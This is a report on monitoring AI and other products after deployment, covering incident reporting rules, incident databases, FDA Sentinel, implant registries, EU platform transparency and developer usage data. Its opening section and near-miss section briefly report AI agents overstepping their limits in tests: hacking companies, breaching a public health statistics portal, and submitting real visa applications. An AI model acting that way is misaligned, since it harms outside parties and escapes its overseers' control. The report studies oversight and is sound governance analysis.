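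Reporting duties are weakest for unreleased models, which matters because developers are likely to be the first and heaviest users of their own strongest systems. Arnold and Llerena expect the difference between what companies use internally and what they sell to grow. If it does, some of the most informative incidents will involve models that are in use but not on sale.

Other cases suggest that disclosure can be slow when it depends on the company's judgement. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Google and Anthropic had disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that a model had hacked three companies during a test, and did so only after a newspaper asked for comment. After an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance system, OpenAI took a month to tell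 the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Fischer and Presta conclude that no such escape has clearly met the state definition. All of these events eventually became public, so voluntary disclosure has some value, but the companies chose when to disclose them and how much to say.

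### What the public databases collect

Public databases can reveal incidents that companies do not report. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, collects reports of any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Most of its material comes from news coverage. Anyone may submit a case, and the database publishes a ranking of contributors to encourage more submissions (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

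The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which searches the news automatically, defines incidents more narrowly, as events that led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. This definition excludes near misses, which the first database includes. A third collection, AIAAIC, includes events that could have caused harm, but only if they have become public.

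Even databases that accept near misses probably hold few of them, because journalists seldom hear about them. News coverage also favours cases with an identifiable victim or a famous company, so a chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly worse medical advice is unlikely to make the news.

Incidents are also difficult to count. If a thousand hospitals use the same faulty model, that could count as one incident or a thousand, and Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's unsettled questions. The AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes, some by cause and some by type of harm, because reasonable people may classify the same event differently. Nobody has applied any of them to the whole database, so a regulator could work out what share of incidents had a particular cause for only part of the database.

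Categories also become outdated quickly. Sidhu and colleagues note that a scheme based on the AI techniques used before the current generation of language models would now put most incidents under "other". But if databases keep revising their categories, regulators cannot reliably compare incidents over time, which they would need to do to judge whether a new rule had worked.

The databases are still useful for finding problems that a provider cannot see or does not want to publicise. Some harms spread across so many people and organisations that only those affected can report them. A public record also puts pressure on companies to monitor their products. But rule-makers who use a collection of news stories as evidence can establish only that a kind of harm occurs, and can learn little about how often without figures for exposure.

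### A study of 480 incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for signs that companies monitor and report failures as the new laws expect. They began with 1,365 records and kept those from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to governance after deployment. Removing deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams, copyright disputes and similar cases left 480 incidents. They then used software to search the accompanying reports and other data for evidence of nine kinds of measure drawn from the EU AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary American framework.

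Organisations' own monitoring revealed only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases revealed the rest. Among the incidents serious enough for Article 73 to be relevant, 82.9% showed no sign of a formal report. Organisations were better at reacting, and recalled, suspended or withdrew the system in 57.5% of cases, though mostly after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure.

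The figure of 82.9% does not mean that companies broke the law. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but Article 73 did not formally apply until August 2026, so most of these companies had no duty to report under it at the time. The database also covers incidents outside the EU. The software searched for words about reporting in texts written largely by journalists, who have little reason to mention that a company sent a form to a regulator, and a confidential report would not appear in such texts at all. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing evidence is different from proven non-compliance, but they still label many of the cases "non-compliant".

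The 5% figure has a different weakness. Incidents that a company finds and fixes itself rarely reach the press, so a database built on news will contain few of them. By contrast, Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of company records of failures in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. Most of these incidents were not the kind of harm a newspaper would cover, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but neither represents AI incidents in general.

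The study's most striking result is also its least reliable. Of the incidents that organisations detected internally, 87.5% counted as at least partly compliant with the EU Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the others. Mumtaz and colleagues take this as a sign that internal monitoring is associated with better compliance, but they caution that the first group is small and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. A more basic problem is that they measured compliance with the duty partly by how the organisation had detected the incident, so incidents caught by internal monitoring were likely to score well almost by definition.

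The study is most useful as a baseline. Article 73 will cover most new high-risk systems in 2029, so a figure still near 83% in a repeat study that year would be harder to excuse.

### Near misses

The Commission says one aim of Article 73 is to detect risks early, but the definition of a serious incident covers only events that have already caused harm. Arnold and Llerena criticize the state laws for the same reason. If companies report only mass casualties or enormous damage, they tell the government little that it would not learn anyway.

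GovAI's brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. An incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 shows what this might add. A model the company was testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but it found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The government processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. Nobody was harmed, but the same mistake with a payment system or a court filing could have been serious, and other developers may run similar tests.

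Established high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. The American rules for medical devices go further than the AI laws because they also cover dangerous malfunctions that hurt nobody. Almost two thirds of the manufacturers' reports that Everhart's team analysed were of malfunctions, which a law limited to actual harm would not have covered.

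The same figure shows the main drawback of requiring near-miss reports, which is their volume. AI providers' automated filters flag huge amounts of suspicious activity, and staff must already sort real incidents from false alarms. A duty to report every event that could have caused harm would pass this work on to a regulator with fewer people and less knowledge of the system. The regulator could miss important reports among thousands of trivial ones. Near misses are also hard to define. If a safeguard blocks a dangerous action by a model, that might be a near miss, or it might simply show that the safeguard works.

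Arnold and Llerena would limit the number of reports by requiring them only for events likely to yield useful lessons. They would include events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security measures. An agency with the power to amend the list could remove a type of event once it is well understood. Under their proposal, companies would report urgent incidents immediately and could summarise the rest in periodic reports.

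That division seems sensible, provided the summaries avoid the gaps found in medical device summaries. Deadlines could also be looser for near misses than for injuries, since a company still containing a problem needs its engineers for that work more than for writing a full report. A short notice on the first day would warn the regulator, and a report a month later would supply the details.

### Safe harbours

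Companies may also keep quiet because a report can be used against them. A company that fails to report under the EU Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and affected users may sue, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. These penalties encourage reporting when the duty is clear, but when it is unclear, as with most near misses, a cautious lawyer may advise against reporting. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. For example, the AI Office judged OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach insufficient and opened an investigation.

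A safe harbour is an authority's promise not to use certain information to punish the company that provides it, usually on condition that the company reports promptly and honestly. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest a weaker protection, which would let companies combine and anonymise their reports.

The risk is that a careless company could avoid the consequences by reporting its own mistakes. Anonymity is also a problem, because an authority that does not know which product failed cannot act on it or check whether the same fault has returned. A pilot makes sense partly because there is little evidence on how AI companies would respond. They might report more, or report only what they expected to become public anyway.

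The protection could cover the report but not the conduct behind it, so that an injured person could still sue on other evidence. A company that reported late, or left out something it knew, would lose the protection. The law would also need to set a minimum standard for the checks that uncover incidents. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report arises only from a company's risk assessments, and no rule specifies how thorough those must be, the company has a reason to do fewer of them.

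## Direct observation through health records, registries and platform data

A safe harbour may make companies more willing to report failures, but someone still has to notice each failure and connect it with the product. Authorities can avoid relying on this by using records that people keep for other reasons. An insurer, for example, logs a hospital stay because it has to pay for it, whether or not a doctor blames a drug. These records also include patients who weren't harmed, so an analyst can calculate the rate of harm.

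### Questions sent to insurers and hospitals

In 2007, three years after Vioxx left the market, Congress required the FDA to build a system of this kind, with access to data on 100 million people by 2012. The agency began with a pilot and launched the full system, Sentinel, in 2016.

Insurers and hospital groups in Sentinel keep their own patient records rather than sending them to a central store. Each formats a copy using the same tables for enrolment, prescriptions, diagnoses and procedures. A query then goes through four stages.

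1. FDA staff define the question: who counts as a new user of the drug, which other drug to compare it with, which diagnosis codes count as the harm, and how many days after a prescription to look.
2. A coordinating centre in Boston turns the question into a program and sends it to the data holders.
3. Each holder runs the program on its own computers.
4. The holders return summary figures, usually without any individual's record, and the centre combines them.

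The blood thinner dabigatran, which the FDA approved in 2010, shows why it helps to know how many people use a drug. Soon after its launch, doctors reported far more serious bleeding with it than with warfarin, the decades-old alternative. The FDA used the Sentinel pilot to compare new users of the two drugs and found 1.6 gastrointestinal bleeds per 100,000 days of use on dabigatran, against 3.5 on warfarin. Doctors already knew that warfarin causes bleeding, so they had probably stopped reporting it.

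Exposure data corrected the impression given by the reports, but that comparison made little allowance for differences between the two groups of patients. A later FDA study of about 134,000 older patients adjusted for these differences and found more gastrointestinal bleeding on dabigatran than on warfarin, but less bleeding in the brain.

Billing records omit untreated harm and medicines that people buy without a prescription, and they don't follow patients who change insurer. They also rarely identify the exact model of an implant, so Sentinel is much better suited to drugs than to devices.

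### Implant registries and the ASR hip

A registry fills that gap by recording every implant of a given type. The Australian Orthopaedic Association's joint registry began in 1999 and covered the whole country by 2002. For each hip or knee replacement, the hospital sends the registry a form with the patient's details, the reason for the operation and the catalogue number of every component. If a surgeon later has to replace a component (a revision), the hospital sends another form and the registry links the two. Registry staff also compare the forms with state governments' hospital records to find operations that were not reported.

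The registry can then calculate how often each model fails. Suppose surgeons implant 1,000 hips of one model and the registry follows them for three years on average, which makes 3,000 component-years. If 60 of the hips need revision, the rate is 2 revisions per 100 component-years. The registry examines a model more closely when its rate is more than twice that of its class and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Statisticians then check whether the patients' age, sex or diagnosis could explain the difference, and a panel of surgeons reviews the result. For published comparisons, the registry also estimates the share of implants revised within a set number of years, allowing for patients who have died and for implants too recent to have reached that age.

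The best-known model to fail this screening was the ASR, a metal-on-metal hip that DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, began selling in 2003. It came in two versions, a resurfacing implant that capped the top of the thigh bone and a total hip replacement. In 2007 the Australian registry identified the resurfacing version as having an unusually high revision rate, and it later did the same for the total hip. DePuy withdrew the ASR from Australia in December 2009, citing commercial reasons, and recalled it worldwide in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000.

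| Type of implant | ASR: revised within five years | All other models of that type |
|---|---|---|
| Resurfacing | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| Total hip replacement | 9.3% | 3.4% |

A surgeon who had implanted 20 ASR hips and revised two could not have known whether the implant was at fault or the failures were due to chance. The registry data could show the difference because they covered thousands of these hips and included a comparison group. When DePuy announced the recall, it cited similar data from the registry for England and Wales, with revision rates of 12% and 13% at five years. The United States had no national joint registry, although surgeons there had implanted tens of thousands of ASR hips.

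Even so, three years passed between the first Australian finding and the recall, because a registry can publish a failure rate but cannot take a product off the market. It also counts a hip replacement as a failure only if the patient has another operation, so a patient who lives with a painful hip without further surgery counts as a success.

### Who should monitor AI devices

AI-enabled medical devices have no equivalent of the joint registry, and an insurance claim seldom records which algorithm read a scan. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure these devices' performance in use. It received more than 100 comments, according to MedTech Dive, and the commenters disagreed mostly about who should do the measuring.

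Device makers thought existing controls were sufficient. AdvaMed, their main American trade group, argued that the FDA's quality management rules already provide for surveillance after sale, and that prescriptive new requirements could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association wanted extra monitoring only in special circumstances. It suggested that "locked" models, which do not change by themselves, may carry less risk and need no monitoring after sale, but that models that keep learning from new data might need it.

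The argument about locked models is weak because drift can affect them too, as it did the sepsis software that Price describes. Models that update themselves may well need closer attention, though.

Hospitals wanted more monitoring and wanted manufacturers to do it. The American Hospital Association proposed monitoring duties that would increase with a device's risk, from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance, and asked the FDA to add AI-specific risks to its adverse event reports. The proposed duties would not have covered administrative tools or software that supports clinical decisions. Many hospitals, especially rural ones, lack the staff to evaluate AI products, and they often cannot see how a model reaches its results. The American College of Surgeons also favoured monitoring by vendors.

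Patients asked for measures closer to their own experience. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wrote that people experience a device's mistakes as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care has changed. Billing records would capture at least the visits and tests, but a malfunction report would capture very little of this.

A duty on manufacturers alone would be hard to meet because the manufacturer may know what its software predicted, but the hospital knows what happened to the patient. The Australian registry divides the work more sensibly, with hospitals filling in a short form and an independent body doing the analysis. For an AI device, the form would need the software version, its output and the eventual diagnosis. Hospitals could supply much of that automatically if their record systems stored it.

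### What platforms send to the EU's database

Online platforms already record nearly everything their users do, so the difficulty is getting access to the data. When a platform restricts content or an account, for example by removing a post, the DSA requires it to send the affected user a "statement of reasons" and to submit a copy without personal data to a public database. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* received about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days in 2026. Platforms classed 43% of the decisions as fully automated. The most common type of violation was "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", from which a regulator can learn very little.

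These records cover what platforms did about content. They omit harmful videos that a platform never acted on, and the number of people who watched a video before the platform removed it. An outsider cannot trace a statement back to the content it concerns.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) tested the quality of the records by comparing all 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms had submitted for the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own transparency reports for the same period. Those reports were the first to use the EU's revised templates.

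The law requires platforms to submit statements "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. LinkedIn and Snapchat generally submitted theirs on the day of the decision and YouTube a day later. The median delay was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X. TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days of the half-year, and Pinterest had a gap of 16 days. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days and then submitted the backlog over the following months. Anyone using the database to follow manipulation in the last weeks of an election campaign would have seen few of X's decisions until after the vote.

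The two sets of figures also contradict each other. The table shows how many actions each platform took on its own initiative against content that broke its terms. Each platform's count should be the same in both sources.

| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the platform's report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
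| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | none | 20.87 |

For actions that followed a user's notice of illegal content, Snapchat's mismatch was in the opposite direction, with about 1.76 million in the database and 2,961 in its report. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as decisions made without automation on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. They suspect that separate teams at X prepare the two sources, because its report was among the best of the eight and its database entries were the worst.

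Comparing two sources can show that at least one is wrong, but an auditor would need the platform's internal logs to tell which.

Even figures for how many people use a platform need checking. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. That figure is far too high even if it includes every Dutch business and a month's foreign tourists. In its report, Google attributes possible overcounting to limits on tracking people across devices, although the figures covered only signed-in users.

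Dividing the counts by the number of users does not make them meaningful either. Pinterest filed about two statements per user in the half-year and X filed about one for every 300 users, but Pinterest is surely not hundreds of times more harmful. Dividing by how often people saw the content would be better, but the database has no field for that.

Some of the platforms' self-reported accuracy figures are also easy to misread. Facebook reported 100% accuracy and 52% recall for its automated moderation. Recall is the share of violating content that a system catches, so by this figure Facebook's system missed almost half. Accuracy can still round to 100% because most posts break no rule, and each harmless post the system leaves alone counts as a correct decision. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for user content and 99.96% for advertisements. The first figure may reflect a mistake or an unusual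 definition, but nobody outside Google can tell.

### Three routes to data under Article 40

The DSA has a second instrument, which lets outsiders ask for data that the database lacks. Article 40 opens three routes.

Authorities have the strongest rights of access to platform data. The European Commission, or the regulator in the country where a platform has its EU base, can demand the data it needs to check whether the platform is complying with the law. Either can also require the platform to explain how its algorithms work, including those that recommend content.

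Researchers can ask a platform directly for access to public data, such as posts and the reactions to them, including real-time access where technically possible. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers to consider whether public data would meet their needs before they apply for other data.

Non-public data is available only to "vetted" researchers. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and make their results available to the public free of charge. They may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or threats to elections, fundamental rights and public health, or to assess what platforms do about those risks.

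For well over a year, this last route was available in law but not in practice. For *Regulating pressing systemic risks*, Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux (2025) sent requests to the responsible authorities in all 27 member states between March and June 2024, soon after the DSA had become fully applicable. They asked only for statistics on illegal content, such as the median time platforms took to remove it. Twenty-five authorities replied, after 18.7 days on average, and none provided data. Several were waiting for the Commission to set out the procedure in a delegated act. The authorities in Luxembourg, Sweden and Malta first agreed to process the request and then reversed their decisions. Slovenia's authority said national law prevented it from handling a request in English.

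The study's design explains some of the refusals. Twenty-one of the requests concerned Wikipedia, which had no EU base on the Commission's list at the time, and many authorities replied that it had since established itself in the Netherlands. The result is therefore weak evidence of how authorities treat requests sent to the right authority under settled rules, but it does show that a legal right to data had no practical effect without a procedure.

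The European Commission adopted the procedure in July 2025, more than a year later than planned, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025). The regulation and Article 40 together set out these steps.

1. The researcher applies through an EU portal, either to the regulator at home or to the one in the country where the platform has its base. Only the second can approve the application.
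2. Within 80 working days, that regulator either sends the platform a "reasoned request", which fixes the date and method of access, or tells the researcher why it will not. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so only because it does not have the data, or because sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide.
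4. If the platform disagrees with that decision, it has five working days to ask for mediation, which the regulator may decline. Mediation must start within 20 working days and end within another 40. If it fails, the regulator's decision stands.
5. The platform gives the researcher access, along with the documentation needed to understand the data.

The process lasts nearly eight months if every step takes its full time, excluding extensions and court cases. The law firm Matheson notes that a platform that thinks a researcher is entitled to nothing may need to appeal under Irish broadcasting law as soon as it receives the request.

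The regulation's examples of data include which content individual users saw, how a platform personalises its recommendations, the results of tests on new features, and logs of changes to moderation systems. Records of what people saw would supply the denominator that the public database lacks. A platform's commercial interests may affect how it provides the data but are not grounds for automatic refusal.

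### The first vetted requests

On 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, Goanta and Iamnitchi's team requested TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and the company's internal moderation guidelines. The Irish regulator rejected the request on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of seven criteria (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*).

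Some of the failures were formal. For example, the three applicants worked full time at two Dutch universities but had not proved it, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. Other failures were more substantial, such as too little justification for the data and period they requested. The applicants had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch administrative law to govern the case, but Irish law applied and the Dutch assessment was only an opinion. Their main lesson was that an application is a legal procedure rather than a grant proposal, and should involve a university's lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start.

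Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and think sensitive data deserves strict safeguards. They applied before the regulators had published most of their guidance, so later applicants should do better. But the team includes a legal scholar, and two members had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure. If this team could not meet the standard, a small research group without legal support has little chance of doing so.

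Regulators were assessing 49 applications on 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Four months later they had still not approved any, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a conference talk reported in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Most of the work falls on the Irish regulator because most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

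### Enforcement

The Commission has been tougher about access to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, partly for failing to give researchers this access. The other grounds concerned X's blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On*. The Commission found that X's terms forbade researchers to collect public posts with their own software and that its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. It announced on 16 July 2026, in *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, that it had approved the company's plan to fix these problems.

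In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok and Meta may have made it hard for researchers to obtain public data (DW's *TikTok, Meta in breach of transparency obligations* (2025)). These findings can lead to fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, the maximum for any breach of the Digital Services Act (Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026)).

The fine on X shows that the Commission is prepared to penalise a platform that obstructs researchers. It does not yet show that the vetted route can be enforced, because no regulator has sent a platform a request through that route.

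### What makes access usable

The health systems work largely because the people asking the questions control the analysis. FDA staff write Sentinel's queries, and the Australian registry decides which comparisons to run. Platforms have tried to keep that control for themselves. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) reports that some platforms proposed that researchers state hypotheses and the platform test them.

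An earlier collaboration between Meta and about two dozen academics suggests why that is risky. A later independent study found that the collaboration's research made Meta's platforms look better at limiting misinformation than they normally were, because the research did not disclose temporary changes to the algorithm around the 2020 US election. Researchers with a log of those changes could have accounted for them.

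Researchers also need to know what data exists to choose a question. The delegated act requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called the early ones highly superficial. Researchers may ask for data that a catalogue omits, though they have to guess what the platform holds and justify the request without having seen the data.

Someone must also be able to check the answer. The Australian registry can compare its forms with hospital records, but the EU database has no independent source to check against. Trujillo and colleagues recommend automatic checks on transparency reports before publication. These would catch wrong codes and missing fields, but not a false number in the right format. Halil and colleagues saw a similar weakness in the draft delegated act. Its mediation procedure covered disputes over changes to a request, but not whether the platform had delivered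 complete and accurate data on time, and the final version has the same limitation. A regulator could reduce the problem by using its own powers under Article 40 to inspect a sample of the internal logs.

Both authorities and companies should have binding deadlines. A fixed limit of a few days for statements of reasons would make delays like X's easier to penalise than the current wording, "without undue delay", does. Halil and colleagues also want sanctions for regulators that miss their deadlines. Sanctions may be hard on an overloaded Irish office, and more staff would probably help more, but at present regulators face no consequences for a slow decision, even though it can end a researcher's project. Pierri and colleagues describe a related problem, in which researchers need data to win funding but also need funding to support them while they apply for data.

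Article 40 is about to apply to an AI service for the first time. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, which have the same data access duties as very large platforms. Pierri and colleagues had argued a year earlier that leaving such models out was a regulatory blind spot. Companies have four months after designation to comply, so researchers should be able to start requesting data on ChatGPT around the end of 2026. But the DSA has no category for AI services, and its examples of data are about feeds, advertisements and moderation, so researchers who want to study chatbot conversations will have to work out for themselves what to request.

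## Usage data held by AI developers

Anyone requesting data on chatbot conversations first needs to know what the developer holds. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. OpenAI's servers process all of these messages, and no outsider has comparable access.

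### What the records show and omit

A developer can count users, conversations and messages, and sort the conversations by task. It also knows when its model refuses a request and when its staff close an account. Automated classifiers check users' messages and the model's replies for breaches of the company's rules. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of checks: fast filters during the conversation, slower classifiers for whatever the filters flag, and periodic searches of the logs for problems the filters missed.

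Records of agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, include actions as well as words. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Message counts are a poor measure of how much people use an agent. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that a blog post typically took 13 rounds of messages in ordinary chat but a single prompt in Claude Code.

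A developer's usage records cover only what happens in the conversation. If a chatbot recommends an adult dose of cough medicine for a child, the developer can find the answer in its logs but cannot learn whether the parent gave the child that dose. The developer may also misjudge a user's intent, especially if the user spreads a harmful project over several companies' models. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges both limits in Anthropic's own analysis.

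Many products also involve several companies. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of a Duolingo language app that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. Duolingo receives its learners' data. The company that hosts the model also processes that data, but customers often expect it to respect their privacy. Some businesses insist on "zero data retention", under which the developer keeps no conversations. But according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), criminals have used stolen customer credentials, and a developer can hardly detect this without monitoring traffic. Anthropic plans to address this by keeping the data in cloud storage that the customer controls.

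Downloadable models are even harder to monitor. When a customer runs one on a cloud service, the cloud company can measure its use. But Stein and colleagues point out that people can run these models on their own hardware, where nobody could collect data at scale. People who want to avoid monitoring have a reason to do this, so figures from the large developers will probably understate deliberate misuse.

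### How Clio summarises conversations

Even when a developer has complete logs, its staff can't read them all. Anthropic uses a system called Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio) to turn conversations into statistics. An analyst could use it, for example, to find out what people ask about medicines.

1. Extract features: a model reads each conversation and answers set questions, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Software counts simpler features, such as the number of messages.
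2. Cluster: software converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups the answers whose numbers are close together.
3. Suppress small groups: the system drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Summarise: a second model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Check: another model removes descriptions that still contain private information.

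The analyst might then see a group of conversations called "ask about children's medicine doses" and its share of all conversations, but could not open any of them.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio matched them to the right broad category with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, it produced no groups containing private information. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so computing costs are not a serious obstacle to this kind of monitoring.

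The 94% figure covers broad topics and does not show how well Clio finds harm. Suppressing small groups also removes rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent, and they treat its results as leads that need confirmation.

Anthropic switches off some of the privacy protections for safety work. It keeps small groups of conversations in the results, which a few authorised staff can trace to accounts. This has exposed abuse that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but together they pointed to a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic closed.

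The company also used Clio to test its classifiers. A model scored how concerning conversations were, and staff compared the scores with the classifiers' flags. In a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes, the classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations. They had also wrongly flagged job applications and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. The number of flags therefore depends on the classifier as well as on users' behaviour, and can change when the company adjusts the classifier.

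### Figures that developers publish

Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, mostly covers work. Earlier editions used seven-day samples of conversations, but the company now samples continuously. The continuous data showed, for example, that tax questions rose to eight times their usual level just before the US filing deadline. The June edition also linked usage to survey answers from about 9,700 people, which is one way to learn something about effects outside the conversation.

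Anthropic chooses what to measure in its usage data and has Claude label the conversations. For its January 2026 report, it asked Claude specific questions about anonymised transcripts (Anthropic, 2026). Outsiders can reanalyse the totals Anthropic releases, but they cannot check whether Claude labelled the conversations correctly.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* presents a study in which the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard analyzed 1.5 million conversations. An outside co-author makes the study more independent than a purely internal one, but other researchers cannot repeat it without access to the conversations.

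Published figures on misuse are harder to check. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations sampled from one week broke the company's election rules. That is about five conversations, so chance could have halved or doubled the figure. Anthropic wrote the rules and used its own software to find the breaches.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) concerns rivals who use fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Anthropic estimates that new defences have cut the data these rivals collect by 90 to 99%. The company also devised the method of measuring this reduction, and outsiders cannot tell how much copying went undetected.

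In October 2025 OpenAI reported that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had at least 700 million weekly users, so this is more than a million people a week, far more than any incident database could record. OpenAI itself defined these signs and what made a reply desirable, and outsiders cannot check how it applied either definition.

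*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows why such figures are still useful. It reports two relevant entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, an increase that might suggest chatbots were becoming more dangerous. It then combines OpenAI's figures with estimates of how many people in the United States used any chatbot.

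| Estimated US conversations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| User seeks support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Chatbot encourages it or fails to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a reply | 60% | 33% |

By this estimate, the number of bad replies rose while the rate fell by almost half. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's 0.15% to both years and to every company, so the rise in exposure reflects only the growth in users. Google had released no comparable figure for its Gemini chatbot by May 2026. Mengesha and colleagues estimate a probability of only about 59% that use grew while harm per use fell.

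### Questions from outside researchers

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that comes closer to an outside check. Research groups at Stanford and Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the analyses and gave the researchers only percentages and descriptions of groups. The arrangement resembles the FDA's Sentinel system, except that Anthropic, which holds the data, also chose the researchers.

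Anthropic could review the results only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information, and details that would help people break its rules. The researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves, so a regulator would have reason to want this figure.

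Mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the company dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading groups. It also warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however minor, and the results will overstate harm. METR checked one measure against outside evidence and found that Claude's estimates of how long tasks take correlated with known times from an earlier study of software developers. A regulator would need similar checks for measures of harm.

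The pilot also excluded data from business customers and from companies that build products on Claude, so a faulty pharmacy chatbot would not have appeared in any of the three studies.

### What governments could request

Stein and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments should collect and connect three kinds of information: which industries and applications use a model, what people do with those applications, and what harm results. Usage figures might show, for example, that many employers screen CVs with the same few systems. A regulator could then compare discrimination complaints across those employers and, if it found a pattern, try to get the shared system corrected.

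They suggest requesting data on total use, use by sector and region, the purpose of requests, how often applications use tools such as web browsers, refusals, and account closures, along with chat logs from users who consent. They also warn that people who know they are sharing their logs may not be typical users, and that a company that must report misuse has an incentive to detect less of it.

Governments could start by asking companies to volunteer data. This is quick and flexible, but the companies that cooperate may differ from those that don't. Governments could also use legal powers. Stein and colleagues cite the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer surveys. That power seems better suited to measuring how much AI is used than to examining conversations.

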